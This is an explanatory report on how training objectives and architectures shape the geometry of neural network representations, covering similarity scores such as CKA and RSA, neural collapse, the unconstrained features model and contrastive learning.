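# Training objective and architecture in the geometry of learned neural representations

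## What is the geometry of a representation, and how is it compared between networks?

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list that a layer produces for a particular input is the network's representation, or embedding, of that input. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per entry, so a thousand photographs give a thousand points. The geometry of the representation is the arrangement of these points, including which inputs lie close together, which lie far apart, and in which directions the points spread out. Psychologists and neuroscientists used this idea long before machine-learning researchers adopted it to find out what a network has learned and whether two networks have learned the same thing.

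The training objective and the architecture may each help explain why a network learns one geometry rather than another. The training objective is the loss, a number that training tries to minimize, together with the labels, targets or pairs of inputs that define it. The architecture is the network's layer types, connections, activation functions, width and depth. The training data and the random starting values also matter. Researchers disagree about how much each factor matters. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks are converging on one shared representation despite differences in objective, data and architecture. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik and colleagues, 2025) found that the objective strongly affects how stable the similarity between two vision networks' representations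 is from one dataset to another, while architecture and size appeared to matter little. This disagreement affects how to interpret a network's representations, because a cluster of points might reflect the world, the training objective or the architecture.

### One photograph, two networks

A colour photograph of a Persian cat, 256 pixels on each side, consists of 196,608 numbers, three for each pixel. A network's first layer computes a new list of numbers from these, and each later layer computes another from the list before it. After dozens of layers, a few hundred or a few thousand numbers remain. In *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, Maiorca (2026) imagines two networks that classify such images equally well. One represents the cat as (0.82, −0.34, 0.91, …) in 512 dimensions, the other as (−0.47, 0.65, −0.23, …) in 2,048. Comparing these lists number by number is pointless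 because the first coordinate of one network has no counterpart in the other. But we can ask of both networks whether the cat lies closer to a dog than to a lorry.

For *n* inputs and a layer of *d* units, the representations form a matrix *X* with *n* rows and *d* columns. Each row is one input's representation, and each column is one unit's activity across all the inputs. Researchers must choose which layer to use. Ciernik and colleagues usually took the last layer before the class scores for classifiers, the average-pooling layer for networks that learn without labels, and the image encoder for networks that learn from images with captions. If a network produces a separate vector for each word or image patch, researchers must also decide how to get one vector per input. Huh and colleagues averaged the vectors for the words in a caption.

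Distances and angles between rows make up the core of the geometry, and inner products tie the two together:

$$\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 = x_i^\top x_i + x_j^\top x_j - 2\,x_i^\top x_j$$

The *n* × *n* table of inner products, $XX^\top$, fixes every distance between the points and every angle between them, measured from the origin. Directions with more variance contribute more to the distances, so if the cloud of points stretches ten times as far in one direction as in another, the long direction dominates. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, observed that networks with different random starting weights develop similar principal components (directions of greatest variance), and therefore similar distances between examples.

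Maiorca demonstrates the difference between geometry and coordinates with five autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then restore it, trained on the same images of handwritten digits. When Maiorca computed the two main directions of variance separately for each network, the five plots showed nearly the same clusters in nearly the same layout. Applying the first network's directions to the other four gave badly misaligned plots, because each network had encoded this similar arrangement along different axes.

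A representation's geometry also differs from the information it contains. The usual test for information is the linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the frozen network's representations and scored by its accuracy. Huh and colleagues rated 78 vision models this way on 19 classification tasks. A probe succeeds whenever a flat boundary separates the classes, which is possible in very different arrangements. In *Representational geometry*, Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) sketched ten hypothetical arrangements of items from two categories. In one, all the items form a single cluster that a plane divides correctly. Another has two well-separated clusters in which every item is still distinct. In a third, each category has shrunk until its members coincide. A probe for the category would do well on all of these. Only the distances between items show that the last arrangement no longer distinguishes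 items within a category.

Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe a real example from the brain. Brain scans by Brouwer and Heeger showed that colours can be told apart from activity in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. The distances between colours match how similar people perceive them to be in a later area, V4, but not in V1.

### What a network is trained to do

Training adjusts the weights of a network step by step so as to lower its loss. Write $z = f(x)$ for the representation of input *x*. In supervised classification people have attached a label *y* to each input, and the usual loss is cross-entropy:

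$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(w_y^\top z + b_y)}{\sum_c \exp(w_c^\top z + b_c)}$$

The last layer learns a weight vector $w_c$ and an offset $b_c$ for each class *c*. The fraction is the probability that the network gives to the correct class, and it grows as the inner product of *z* with that class's weight vector increases relative to its inner products with the other classes' vectors.

Contrastive learning needs no labels. Van den Oord and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced its best-known loss, InfoNCE, to make a network recognise a later piece of a sequence from the context before it. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) gives the form now common for images:

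$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(z,\,z^+)/\tau}}{e^{\cos(z,\,z^+)/\tau} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\cos(z,\,z_k^-)/\tau}}$$

The vectors *z* and $z^+$ represent a positive pair, two inputs that count as views of the same thing. The *K* vectors $z_k^-$ represent unrelated inputs, called negatives, and cos is cosine similarity. The loss falls when *z* is closer in angle to $z^+$ than to the negatives. In the standard recipe, described in *Understanding InfoNCE* (2025), the positive pair is two randomly altered versions of one image, made for example by cropping it or shifting its colours. The negatives are altered versions of other images in the same training batch. The temperature τ sets how strongly small differences in similarity affect the weight each candidate receives. At τ = 0.1, raising a candidate's cosine similarity to *z* by 0.2 multiplies its weight by e², or about 7.4.

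Van den Oord and colleagues also showed that the optimal score for a candidate is proportional to its probability given the context, divided by its overall probability. Two inputs should thus score as highly similar when they occur together far more often than chance would predict, so these scores depend on which inputs researchers choose to treat as occurring together.

The same formula, InfoNCE, also links images with text. OpenAI's CLIP has one encoder for images and another for captions. A photograph and its caption form the positive pair, and the other captions in the batch are the negatives. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, list CLIP and Google's ALIGN as the early models of this type. InfoNCE belongs to a wider family of joint-embedding objectives, which make the representations of positive pairs agree while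 preventing all inputs from collapsing to one point. InfoNCE uses negatives to prevent collapse, but some objectives in the family use other methods.

A reconstruction objective hides or corrupts part of the input and makes the network restore it. For an image with a set *M* of hidden patches, a common version is the mean squared error

$$L = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{p \in M} \lVert x_p - g(f(\tilde{x}))_p \rVert^2$$

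where $\tilde{x}$ is the image with its patches missing and *g* is a decoder, a second network that turns the representation back into pixels. Every wrong pixel adds to this loss, so *f* has to keep whatever helps to fill the gaps, including the texture of the grass and the direction of the light.

Language models mostly learn by next-token prediction. A token is a word or a fragment of one, and the loss over a text is

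$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

A language model's next-token loss falls when the representation at each position carries information that helps predict the next token. The network computes the probability *p* of that token with the same fraction of exponentials as an image classifier, but its classes are the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary. BERT, an older language model, instead fills in hidden tokens from the words on both sides, so its loss is a reconstruction objective for text.

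Classification, InfoNCE and next-token prediction all use the same loss formula. Each scores a list of candidates and takes the negative logarithm of the correct candidate's share of the total. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) describes InfoNCE as multiclass classification, in which the network picks the positive out of a set of samples. The losses differ in what the candidates are and which one is correct. A classifier has to pick the label "cat" for every cat image, whereas a contrastive network, given one crop of a cat image, has to pick the other crop of the same image and reject the other cats in the batch.

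This report counts labels, augmentations (the random alterations) and the choice of positive pairs as part of the objective, because without them the formula does not specify which inputs belong together. Some authors count them as data, and the boundary is debatable. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026), a theoretical analysis of contrastive learning, treats the rule for sampling pairs as separate from the loss. Ciernik and colleagues sort their models by objective, training data, architecture and size, but acknowledge that these attributes often go together. For example, a network that learns from captions needs a dataset with captions. The broad definition used here makes the objective look more important relative to architecture, because it credits the objective with effects that others would attribute to the data. The training images or texts themselves count as data under either definition.

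### How a network is built

Convolutional networks slide small filters across an image and apply the same weights at every position, so a local pattern such as an edge produces the same response wherever it appears. Later layers respond to larger regions of the image. ResNet, the most widely used family, has connections that skip a layer and add its input to its output, which makes very deep networks trainable.

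A recurrent network processes a sequence one element at a time, updating a single state vector at each step from the previous state and the new element. Anything it retains from the beginning of a sentence has to fit in that vector.

Transformers hold one vector per token and, rather than reading the tokens step by step, update every vector in each layer with a weighted average over the others. The weights depend on the contents of the vectors. This operation, called attention, connects distant positions directly. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and the vision transformer applies the design to images by cutting them into patches and treating each patch as a token.

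Researchers can train most of these architectures with most objectives. For example, they can train a ResNet or a vision transformer with either class labels or InfoNCE, which lets them ask whether the objective or the architecture matters more.

### Scores for comparing two networks

To compare the geometries of two networks, researchers show both networks the same inputs, called the stimulus set, and compute a single score from the resulting activation matrices, *X* and *Y*. The matrices may have different numbers of columns, and a column in one has no matching column in the other. Scores differ in how they handle this mismatch and in which changes to a representation they ignore.

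Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where comparing two brains raises the same difficulty. Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe it in three steps. Researchers record the pattern of activity for each stimulus, compute a table of the dissimilarities between every pair of patterns, and correlate the tables from two brains, or from a brain and a model. No step requires matching individual neurons between the two systems. The correlation is often Spearman's, which uses only the ranking of the pairs from most to least alike. With Euclidean distances in the table, the score is unchanged by rotation, reflection, a shift of all points, uniform rescaling, or any other distortion that preserves the ranking of the distances.

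RSA is a general procedure more than a single score, because the table can be filled in different ways. A popular alternative is to use one minus the correlation between two activity patterns. This discards the average level of activity for each stimulus, as neuroscientists often want. But the values depend on the axes, so a rotation can change the score, as Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues note in their 2023 survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*.

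Linear CKA, short for centred kernel alignment, uses inner products. Kornblith and colleagues brought it into the study of neural networks. One first subtracts from each column its mean, which moves the centre of the cloud to the origin, and then computes

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F \,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Kornblith and colleagues point out that the numerator equals the sum of products, entry by entry, of the two tables $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$. CKA is therefore the cosine of the angle between two similarity tables, each treated as one long vector. It runs from 0 to 1.

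CKA can be calculated by hand for three inputs and two networks, A and B, with one unit each. Network A codes the inputs as (−1, 0, 1), which already has mean zero. Network B codes them as (0, 0, 3), which centres to (−1, −1, 2). The inner product of the two centred columns is 1 + 0 + 2 = 3, and its square is 9. The inner product of each column with itself is 2 for A and 6 for B, so CKA is 9 / (2 × 6) = 0.75. Both networks place the third input far from the first, but A places the second input halfway between them, while B gives it the same value as the first.

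If the second network multiplied all its activations by ten, the numerator and the denominator would both grow a hundredfold and the score would stay at 0.75. A representation compared with a rotated or uniformly rescaled copy of itself scores exactly 1. RSA with Euclidean distances gives the same toy networks a lower score of 0.5. This is the rank correlation between their distances for the pairs 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3, which are (1, 2, 1) in one network and (0, 3, 3) in the other. Neither score is the true similarity, and a score of 0.75 on one measure has no fixed equivalent on another.

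Orthogonal Procrustes distance takes a more direct route. It rotates and reflects one cloud of points until it fits the other as closely as possible and reports what is left over:

$$d(X,Y) = \min_{Q^\top Q = I} \lVert XQ - Y \rVert_F$$

For the two centred columns above, the only options are to flip the sign or leave it alone, and the best fit leaves a distance of √2, about 1.41. This measure ignores only rotation and reflection. If the second network doubled its activations, the distance would rise to 3.74, so researchers often centre and normalise the matrices first. The basic version also requires equal numbers of dimensions. Procrustes alignment is useful in practice because it gives the rotation as well as the distance. Maiorca recounts how researchers used an orthogonal map to match the word embeddings of different languages.

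The mutual nearest-neighbour score discards nearly all of this detail. For each input one lists its *k* nearest neighbours in each network and counts how many appear on both lists:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_X(i) \cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

Huh and colleagues used *k* = 10 over 1,000 photographs of scenes. A score of 0.3 would mean that, on average, the two networks share three of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) stresses that the networks need not agree on the distances to those neighbours or on their order. Anything outside the lists has no effect on the score.

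Huh and colleagues turned to this score after their first attempts with CKA showed only a very weak trend towards alignment. They argue that CKA is too strict because it also requires agreement about how far an orange is from Bill Gates. That is a reasonable argument about what matters in a representation, but it means that the evidence for convergence primarily concerns neighbourhoods. The score also has arbitrary settings. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) notes that it approaches 1 for any pair of networks as *k* approaches *n*, the size of the stimulus set. With the three toy inputs and *k* = 2, any two networks would score 1. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) derive a chance level of *k*/(*n* − 1), which is about 0.01 for Huh and colleagues' settings.

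| Does the score ignore … | rotation and reflection? | uniform rescaling? | a shift of all points? | stretching along one direction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA (Euclidean distances, rank correlation) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Procrustes distance, without normalising | yes | no | no | no |
| Mutual nearest neighbours (cosine similarity) | yes | yes | no | only if the neighbours stay the same |
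| Accuracy of an ideal linear probe | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Researchers disagree about the last column of the table. A stretch along one direction is an invertible linear map, and the next layer of the network can undo such a map by adjusting its weights. Raghu and colleagues, who proposed a measure based on canonical correlations in 2017, argued that a similarity score should therefore ignore all invertible linear maps. Kornblith and colleagues objected. They proved that a score with this property gives the same result for every full-rank representation with at least as many units as there are inputs, which makes it useless for wide layers. They also pointed out that gradient descent learns first along the directions of large variance, so a stretch affects further learning even though it preserves the information in the representation.

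If we side with Kornblith and colleagues, a low CKA is ambiguous. For example, if one network represents four inputs as (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and a second represents them identically except that its first coordinate is three times as large, CKA drops to 0.78, although an ideal linear probe could decode exactly the same information from both. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) adds that duplicated and redundant units can also lower the raw score between networks that agree in substance. High scores also need careful interpretation, because Gröger and colleagues show that raw values can rise with the width and depth of the networks.

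In practice the measures often rank pairs of networks similarly. Huh and colleagues found that most of their measures were highly correlated across the 78 vision models, and Ciernik and colleagues report the same for linear CKA, RSA and a version of CKA that emphasises short distances. The choice of inputs can matter as much as the choice of score, because a score describes only the inputs used to compute it. In an example from Ciernik and colleagues, two networks may arrange photographs of raccoons similarly but photographs of sunflowers differently. The number of inputs needed depends on the score. Ciernik and colleagues found that a diverse sample of 10,000 images was enough for linear CKA on a collection as large as ImageNet, the standard set of more than a million labelled photographs. Huh and colleagues used the mutual nearest-neighbour score to compare language models with vision models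 on 1,024 captioned pictures, and found closer alignment for the better language models. *Back into Plato's Cave* reports that this trend weakens when the set is larger.

With these tools, the effects of objective and architecture can be compared on three measurable properties. Clustering is the degree to which inputs of one class lie closer to each other than to other inputs. In the extreme case, called neural collapse, each class shrinks to a point. Invariance to nuisance variation is the degree to which a representation stays the same when features irrelevant to the task change, such as the lighting in a photograph or the voice speaking a word. Researchers measure it by changing only one such feature and seeing how far the representation moves. Consistency across models, which CKA and similar measures estimate, is the degree to which a network with a different loss or architecture arranges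 the same inputs in the same way.

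## Why do classification losses pull each class into a tight cluster?

Cross-entropy keeps falling after a network has learned to classify every training image correctly, because raising the probability of the correct class always lowers it further. Engineers often continue training well past that point. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) measured the last layer's representations during this period. Each class's representations shrink towards a single point, and the points for different classes spread out symmetrically. The paper named this process neural collapse.

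### The four properties

Write *K* for the number of classes, $\mu_k$ for the mean representation of the training images in class *k*, and $\mu_G$ for the mean over all training images. As training continues, four things happen:

- The representations of the images in class *k* converge to $\mu_k$.
- Seen from $\mu_G$, the class means become equally long, and the cosine between any two of them approaches −1/(*K* − 1).
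- The last layer's weight vector for class *k* comes to point in the same direction as $\mu_k - \mu_G$.
- The network's decision comes to agree with a simple rule: choose the class whose mean is nearest.

Papyan and colleagues trained three families of convolutional networks (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image collections, from the handwritten digits of MNIST to ImageNet. Every class had the same number of images. They trained 480 networks in all, because they tried 10 or 25 learning rates for each combination of network and dataset and kept the one with the lowest final test error. To track the shrinking of the classes they computed

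$$\frac{1}{K}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right)$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the representations around their class means, $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class means around the global mean, and † marks a pseudo-inverse. The value is zero when every class is a point. It fell during training and kept falling after the networks had stopped making errors on the training set. The lengths and angles of the class means evened out too. The last two properties turned out to need no explanation of their own. Papyan and colleagues proved that an optimal last layer must have both of them once the classes have shrunk to points and spread out evenly.

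Most of these measurements concern training images. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran also looked at test images in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022), and found that a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, did not collapse on them. In some settings, more collapse on the training set went with worse results on the test set. Papyan and colleagues had reported a small benefit. Test accuracy rose by a median of 0.35 percentage points between the first error-free epoch and the last, though it fell for two of the three networks on ImageNet. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* rejects the neural collapse hypothesis because neither the feature layers of deep networks nor the inferior temporal cortex, a high-level visual area of the brain, show full collapse. It seems best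 to treat neural collapse as a limit that training approaches, though not always closely.

### Where the angle comes from

The number −1/(*K* − 1) follows from a short calculation. Let $u_1, \dots, u_K$ be vectors of length 1 that point from the global mean towards the class means. The squared length of their sum cannot be negative:

$$0 \le \Big\lVert \sum_k u_k \Big\rVert^2 = K + \sum_{j \ne k} u_j^\top u_k$$

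The last sum contains *K*(*K* − 1) cosines, so their average is at least −1/(*K* − 1). If all pairs have the same angle, the widest possible angle has this minimum cosine, and the vectors reach it exactly when they sum to zero. The resulting shape is a regular simplex.

With two classes, the means lie on opposite sides of the centre. With three, their directions from the centre are 120 degrees apart (a cosine of −1/2), for example (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2), which sum to zero. With four, the means form a regular tetrahedron, and their directions from the centre are about 109.5 degrees apart. The angle is 96.4 degrees for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 90.06 degrees for the thousand classes of ImageNet.

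In a simplex all class means are equally far apart, so a fully collapsed network would place the Persian cat exactly as far from a dog as from a lorry. Its geometry would encode only the labels. Any two fully collapsed networks with the same labels would have the same pairwise similarities, up to scale, and their linear CKA on the training images would be 1 whatever their architectures. If real networks collapsed fully, the geometry of the last layer would therefore depend on the training objective and not on the architecture.

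### Taking the network out of the problem

Proving anything about what a deep network converges to is hard because its layers interact in complicated ways. Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020), in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, avoided this difficulty by leaving the network out of their model. Training a real network can move a representation $z = f(x)$ only by changing the weights of *f*, but their unconstrained features model has no *f*, so the optimisation can put each training image's representation anywhere. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, defend this simplification by pointing out that modern networks have enough parameters to produce practically any arrangement of their training points.

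Leaving out the offsets, the problem becomes

$$\min_{W,\,Z}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(W z_{k,i},\, k) + \frac{\lambda_W}{2}\lVert W\rVert_F^2 + \frac{\lambda_Z}{2}\lVert Z\rVert_F^2$$

where $z_{k,i}$ is the representation of image *i* in class *k*, *Z* collects all of these, *W* holds the weight vectors $w_k$ of the last layer, and ℓ is the loss. The two penalties stand in for weight decay, the customary penalty on large weights. Without them the vectors would grow forever, since longer vectors always lower cross-entropy once the classification is right. No pixel and no layer appears anywhere in this expression, so the solution cannot depend on them. One can see in four steps why it is a simplex.

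**Each class becomes a point.** With *W* fixed, every image in class *k* contributes the same function of its representation, namely the loss plus a multiple of the representation's squared length. For cross-entropy, this function is strictly convex (bowl-shaped), with a single lowest point $z_k$ that is the best position for every image in the class.

**The wrong classes get equal scores.** Cross-entropy depends only on how far the correct class's score leads each of the others. For a given average lead *m*,

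$$\ell \ge \log\!\left(1 + (K-1)\,e^{-m}\right)$$

with equality only when all the leads are the same. With three classes, leads of 2 and 2 give a loss of 0.24, while leads of 1 and 3, which have the same average, give 0.35. The close competitor costs more than the distant one saves.

**Representations line up with weight vectors.** Subtracting the mean weight vector from every $w_k$ leaves all the leads unchanged and reduces the penalty, so the weight vectors sum to zero at the optimum. The average lead for class *k* is then $\frac{K}{K-1}\, w_k^\top z_k$, which for fixed lengths is greatest when $z_k$ points along $w_k$. The bound above is also convex in *m*, so the loss is lower when every class has the same lead than when some have larger leads than others. The penalty for equal leads is smallest when all the weight vectors share one length and all the representations share another.

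The weight vectors now have equal lengths and sum to zero, and $w_j^\top z_k$ is the same for every wrong class *j*. Since $z_k$ is parallel to $w_k$, the inner products $w_j^\top w_k$ are equal too. By the calculation in the previous section, the cosine of the angle between any two weight vectors is therefore −1/(*K* − 1).

Zhou, You and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Losses Created Equal*, give a full proof for balanced classes and representations with more dimensions than there are classes. Zhu and colleagues had already shown that the problem is easy to solve despite not being convex, because every point where the slope is zero, apart from the simplex solutions, is a saddle from which the loss can still decrease. They concluded that any method able to escape saddles will reach a simplex, and in their experiments several optimisers did. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural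 Collapse* (2026) takes the opposite view of the optimiser's role.

### What the model hides

The argument would still hold if someone shuffled the labels at random. Each arbitrary group of images would collapse to a point, and the points would form the same simplex. The model can therefore explain a pattern that appears in so many networks, but it can't be used to determine whether a network has learned what cats look like or has memorised the training labels. Mixon and colleagues acknowledged that their model has no implications for new images, because only training images have representations in it.

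Shuffled labels do slow the training of real networks. *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Graf, Hofer and colleagues, 2021) found that a ResNet-18 needed more steps to fit CIFAR-10 as a larger share of the labels became random. The number of steps grew roughly in proportion to that share under cross-entropy, and faster under a supervised contrastive loss. The images, the network and the loss thus all affect how hard the optimum is to reach, even when they don't change where it is.

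The model's penalty also differs from real weight decay, which acts on the weights of every layer. Some arrangements of the training points may need much larger weights than others, depending on the images and the architecture, so the arrangement that minimises the sum of loss and penalty might not be a simplex. *CÆNL* (2026) reviews results of this kind. In versions of the model with several layers on top of the free representations, solutions of lower rank sometimes achieve a smaller sum than collapse does. For shallow networks, Hong and Ling found that the conditions for collapse depend on the architecture and on how much signal the data contain, and that networks that collapse can still generalise poorly.

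Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) closed part of this gap in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*. They proved that in deep enough ResNets and transformers with weight decay and layer normalisation, every global optimum of the cross-entropy or squared-error loss is close to collapse. The distance from perfect collapse shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of blocks.

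Their proof relies on skip connections, which let a network keep the total penalty small by spreading a transformation over many blocks. As a one-dimensional example, suppose the blocks of a residual network must together multiply a number by *e*, about 2.72, and that each block adds *x* times its input to the input. One block needs *x* = 1.72, which gives a penalty of *x*² = 2.95. Ten blocks need *x* = 0.105 each, and their penalties add up to 0.11. With a hundred blocks the total is 0.01. A very deep network can therefore move its training points to any positions with almost no penalty. This leaves only the loss and the penalty on the last layer, which make up the unconstrained features model.

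The result holds under ordinary weight decay if each block's feed-forward part has one linear layer. Standard transformers have two, and then the proof requires the penalty to weaken as the network gets deeper; with a constant penalty, Súkeník and colleagues give a dataset on which collapse never occurs. They also assume that identical inputs always have identical labels, which is not true in next-token prediction. And a theorem about global optima does not guarantee that gradient descent finds one. To test what happens in practice, they trained ResNets and transformers of 2 to 34 blocks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of film reviews, for 5,000 epochs each, and found that deeper networks ended up closer to collapse. So the architecture helps determine how close a network of any finite depth comes to the simplex, and its influence disappears only in the limit of infinite depth.

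### Different losses, same optimum

The four-step argument used little that is specific to cross-entropy. According to Zhou and colleagues, it matters only that the loss treats all wrong classes alike and has a lower bound in terms of the average lead, as above. Label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct class slightly below full confidence, and focal loss, which gives more weight to hard examples, both meet these conditions. Earlier work had covered squared error separately. All four losses have the simplex as their optimum, so their optimal representations are the same up to rotation and scale.

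Zhou and colleagues trained wide ResNets with each of four losses. On CIFAR-10, all four losses produced collapse within 800 epochs, and test accuracies were nearly the same. With narrower networks or shorter training, the losses gave different results. Their conclusion that the losses are equivalent therefore applies to large networks and long training. They left open whether it extends to transfer to other tasks.

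Unlike cross-entropy, the supervised contrastive loss has no class weight vectors. It compares the images in a batch with each other, pulling together those with the same label and pushing apart those with different labels. Graf and colleagues proved that its minimum is again a simplex with one point per class. When they trained ResNet-18 networks with each loss, the contrastive loss came closer to that arrangement, with tighter classes and more evenly spaced means.

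If five loss formulas lead to the same geometry, the labels must largely determine it. Different labels would produce different clusters, since each label defines its own point. In this report, the objective includes both the labels and the loss formula, but which images share a label affects the optimum far more than how the loss penalises mistakes.

### A ReLU at the end

A small change in architecture can alter the arrangement even in the idealised model. A standard ResNet applies ReLU, the most common activation function, just before its last layer. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the representations have no negative coordinates, and the inner product of any two cannot be negative. The angle between two class means, measured from the origin, therefore cannot exceed 90 degrees, but the simplex requires a larger angle.

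Graf and colleagues noticed the effect in their measurements. Their ResNets clearly fell short of the ideal cosine of −0.11 with ten classes, but the researchers could not see any difference from the ideal of −0.01 with a hundred classes.

*Symmetric Neural-Collapse Representations with Supervised Contrastive Loss* (Kini, Vakilian and colleagues, 2023) shows that, with a ReLU on the final representation, the supervised contrastive loss is lowest when each class is a point and the class means are mutually orthogonal. For three classes, the means could be (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are 90 degrees apart instead of 120. The loss falls as the inner products between different classes fall, and the ReLU keeps these products from going below zero. ResNets trained on four image datasets converged to this arrangement.

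The architecture has only moved the simplex away from the origin. The distances between orthogonal vectors of equal length are in the same proportions as in a centred simplex. Subtracting the mean, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), from the three vectors turns the first into (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), and the others follow the same pattern. The cosine between any two is then −1/2, as in a centred simplex. Papyan and colleagues could find a simplex in ResNets that end in a ReLU because they subtracted the global mean before measuring angles. Linear CKA also centres the data, so it cannot detect the shift, but comparing raw representations by cosine similarity reveals it.

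The ReLU makes a bigger difference when some classes have many more images than others. Without it, the class means lose their symmetry under the supervised contrastive loss, as they do under cross-entropy. Kini and colleagues found that with the ReLU, the means were orthogonal even when the large classes had a hundred times as many images as the small ones. The ReLU did not harm accuracy. On CIFAR-100 with balanced classes, the networks scored 72.3% with it and 72.2% without it. The networks converged much less well when the same images shared a batch in every epoch.

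### How the losses differ in ordinary training

Most networks in use stop well short of collapse. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, compared nine objectives under more ordinary conditions. They trained eight ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with each, tuning the settings and the stopping point for accuracy. Some of the nine are separate losses and others are cross-entropy with an added regulariser. They measured class separation as

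$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}}$$

where the numerator is the average cosine distance between images of the same class and the denominator is the average over all classes. Full collapse would give 1. They then froze the networks and trained linear probes on eight other image collections, among them Stanford Cars, which asks for the model of a car.

| Objective | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Class separation *R*² | Linear probe on Cars (%) | Average on eight tasks after fine-tuning (%) |
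|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (softmax) | 77.0 | 0.35 | 60.3 | 86.2 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.42 | 54.8 | 86.3 |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 77.9 | 0.43 | 56.1 | 86.3 |
| Dropout before the last layer | 77.5 | 0.46 | 54.7 | 86.4 |
| Logit normalisation | 77.8 | 0.52 | 45.4 | 85.2 |
| Extra weight decay on the last layer | 77.7 | 0.57 | 50.3 | 86.4 |
| Logit penalty | 77.7 | 0.60 | 48.3 | 86.2 |
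| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.64 | 36.7 | 85.1 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.85 | 15.3 | 85.6 |

ImageNet accuracies differ by less than one point, but class separation ranges from 0.35 to 0.85. On average, probes did worse on other tasks when separation was greater, with a rank correlation of −0.93. A network that clusters all sports cars tightly has lost much of the information that distinguishes one car model from another. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) describes the same trade-off when the training labels are coarser than the later task's labels.

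The exceptions support this reading. Oxford-IIIT Pets was the only dataset where slightly greater separation helped, and 25 of its 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes. When Kornblith and colleagues trained a new last layer for the original ImageNet classes, using 40,000 images the networks had not seen in training, the well-separated representations did better. The networks that produced them had specialised in their training classes and become worse at telling other things apart.

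This is compatible with the finding that all losses are equal, because the two studies looked at different stages of training. Zhou and colleagues describe where training ends if it goes on long enough in a large enough network. The cross-entropy networks on ImageNet, with a separation of 0.35, were still far from that point, and the choice of loss strongly affected how close each network got. Kornblith and colleagues also varied the temperature, a single constant in the cosine softmax loss, while keeping the labels and architecture fixed. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.08 increased separation from 0.24 to 0.77 and cut accuracy on Cars from 62.9% to 25.7%. In networks used in practice, then, the labels alone do not determine the geometry.

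Kornblith and colleagues used linear CKA to compare 18 networks, two for each objective, block by block. The networks had similar representations up to about the thirteenth of the sixteen blocks, whatever the loss, and diverged consistently only in the last third. This fits the last column of the table. The original loss hardly mattered when the researchers fine-tuned whole networks on a new task, since fine-tuning mostly rewrites the late layers. The experiment cannot establish why the earlier blocks were similar, because all 18 networks shared an architecture, a dataset and a set of labels, and any of these could be responsible. The main results also held for a second architecture, Inception v3, but all the networks were of moderate size and learned from labels.

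### Clusters without labels

Networks trained without labels, using a contrastive loss such as InfoNCE, still tend to cluster their representations by class. This is odd, because the loss pushes each image away from all the others, including those of its own class. Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*, argue that pushing away images of the same class makes little difference when there are many classes, because they are only a small share of the images being pushed away.

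They compare two losses. One is a variant of InfoNCE that leaves the positive pair out of the denominator and sums over all other images. The other uses labels for a single purpose, to remove images of the same class from that sum. Every cosine lies between −1 and 1, so every term of the sum lies between 1/*e* and *e*, and no term is more than *e*² times as large as another. With *K* balanced classes, the images of the same class can therefore add at most a fraction *e*²/(*K* − 1) to the rest of the sum. This gives

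$$0 \le L_{\text{no labels}} - L_{\text{labels}} \le \log\!\left(1 + \frac{e^2}{K-1}\right)$$

The limit, which holds for any network and any data, is 0.60 for 10 classes, 0.07 for 100 and 0.007 for 1,000. Luthra and colleagues also proved, with the unconstrained features model, that the version with labels has its minimum at a simplex with one point per class. Two different cats end up in the same place because both face the same repulsion from everything that is not a cat, even though nothing in that loss pulls them together.

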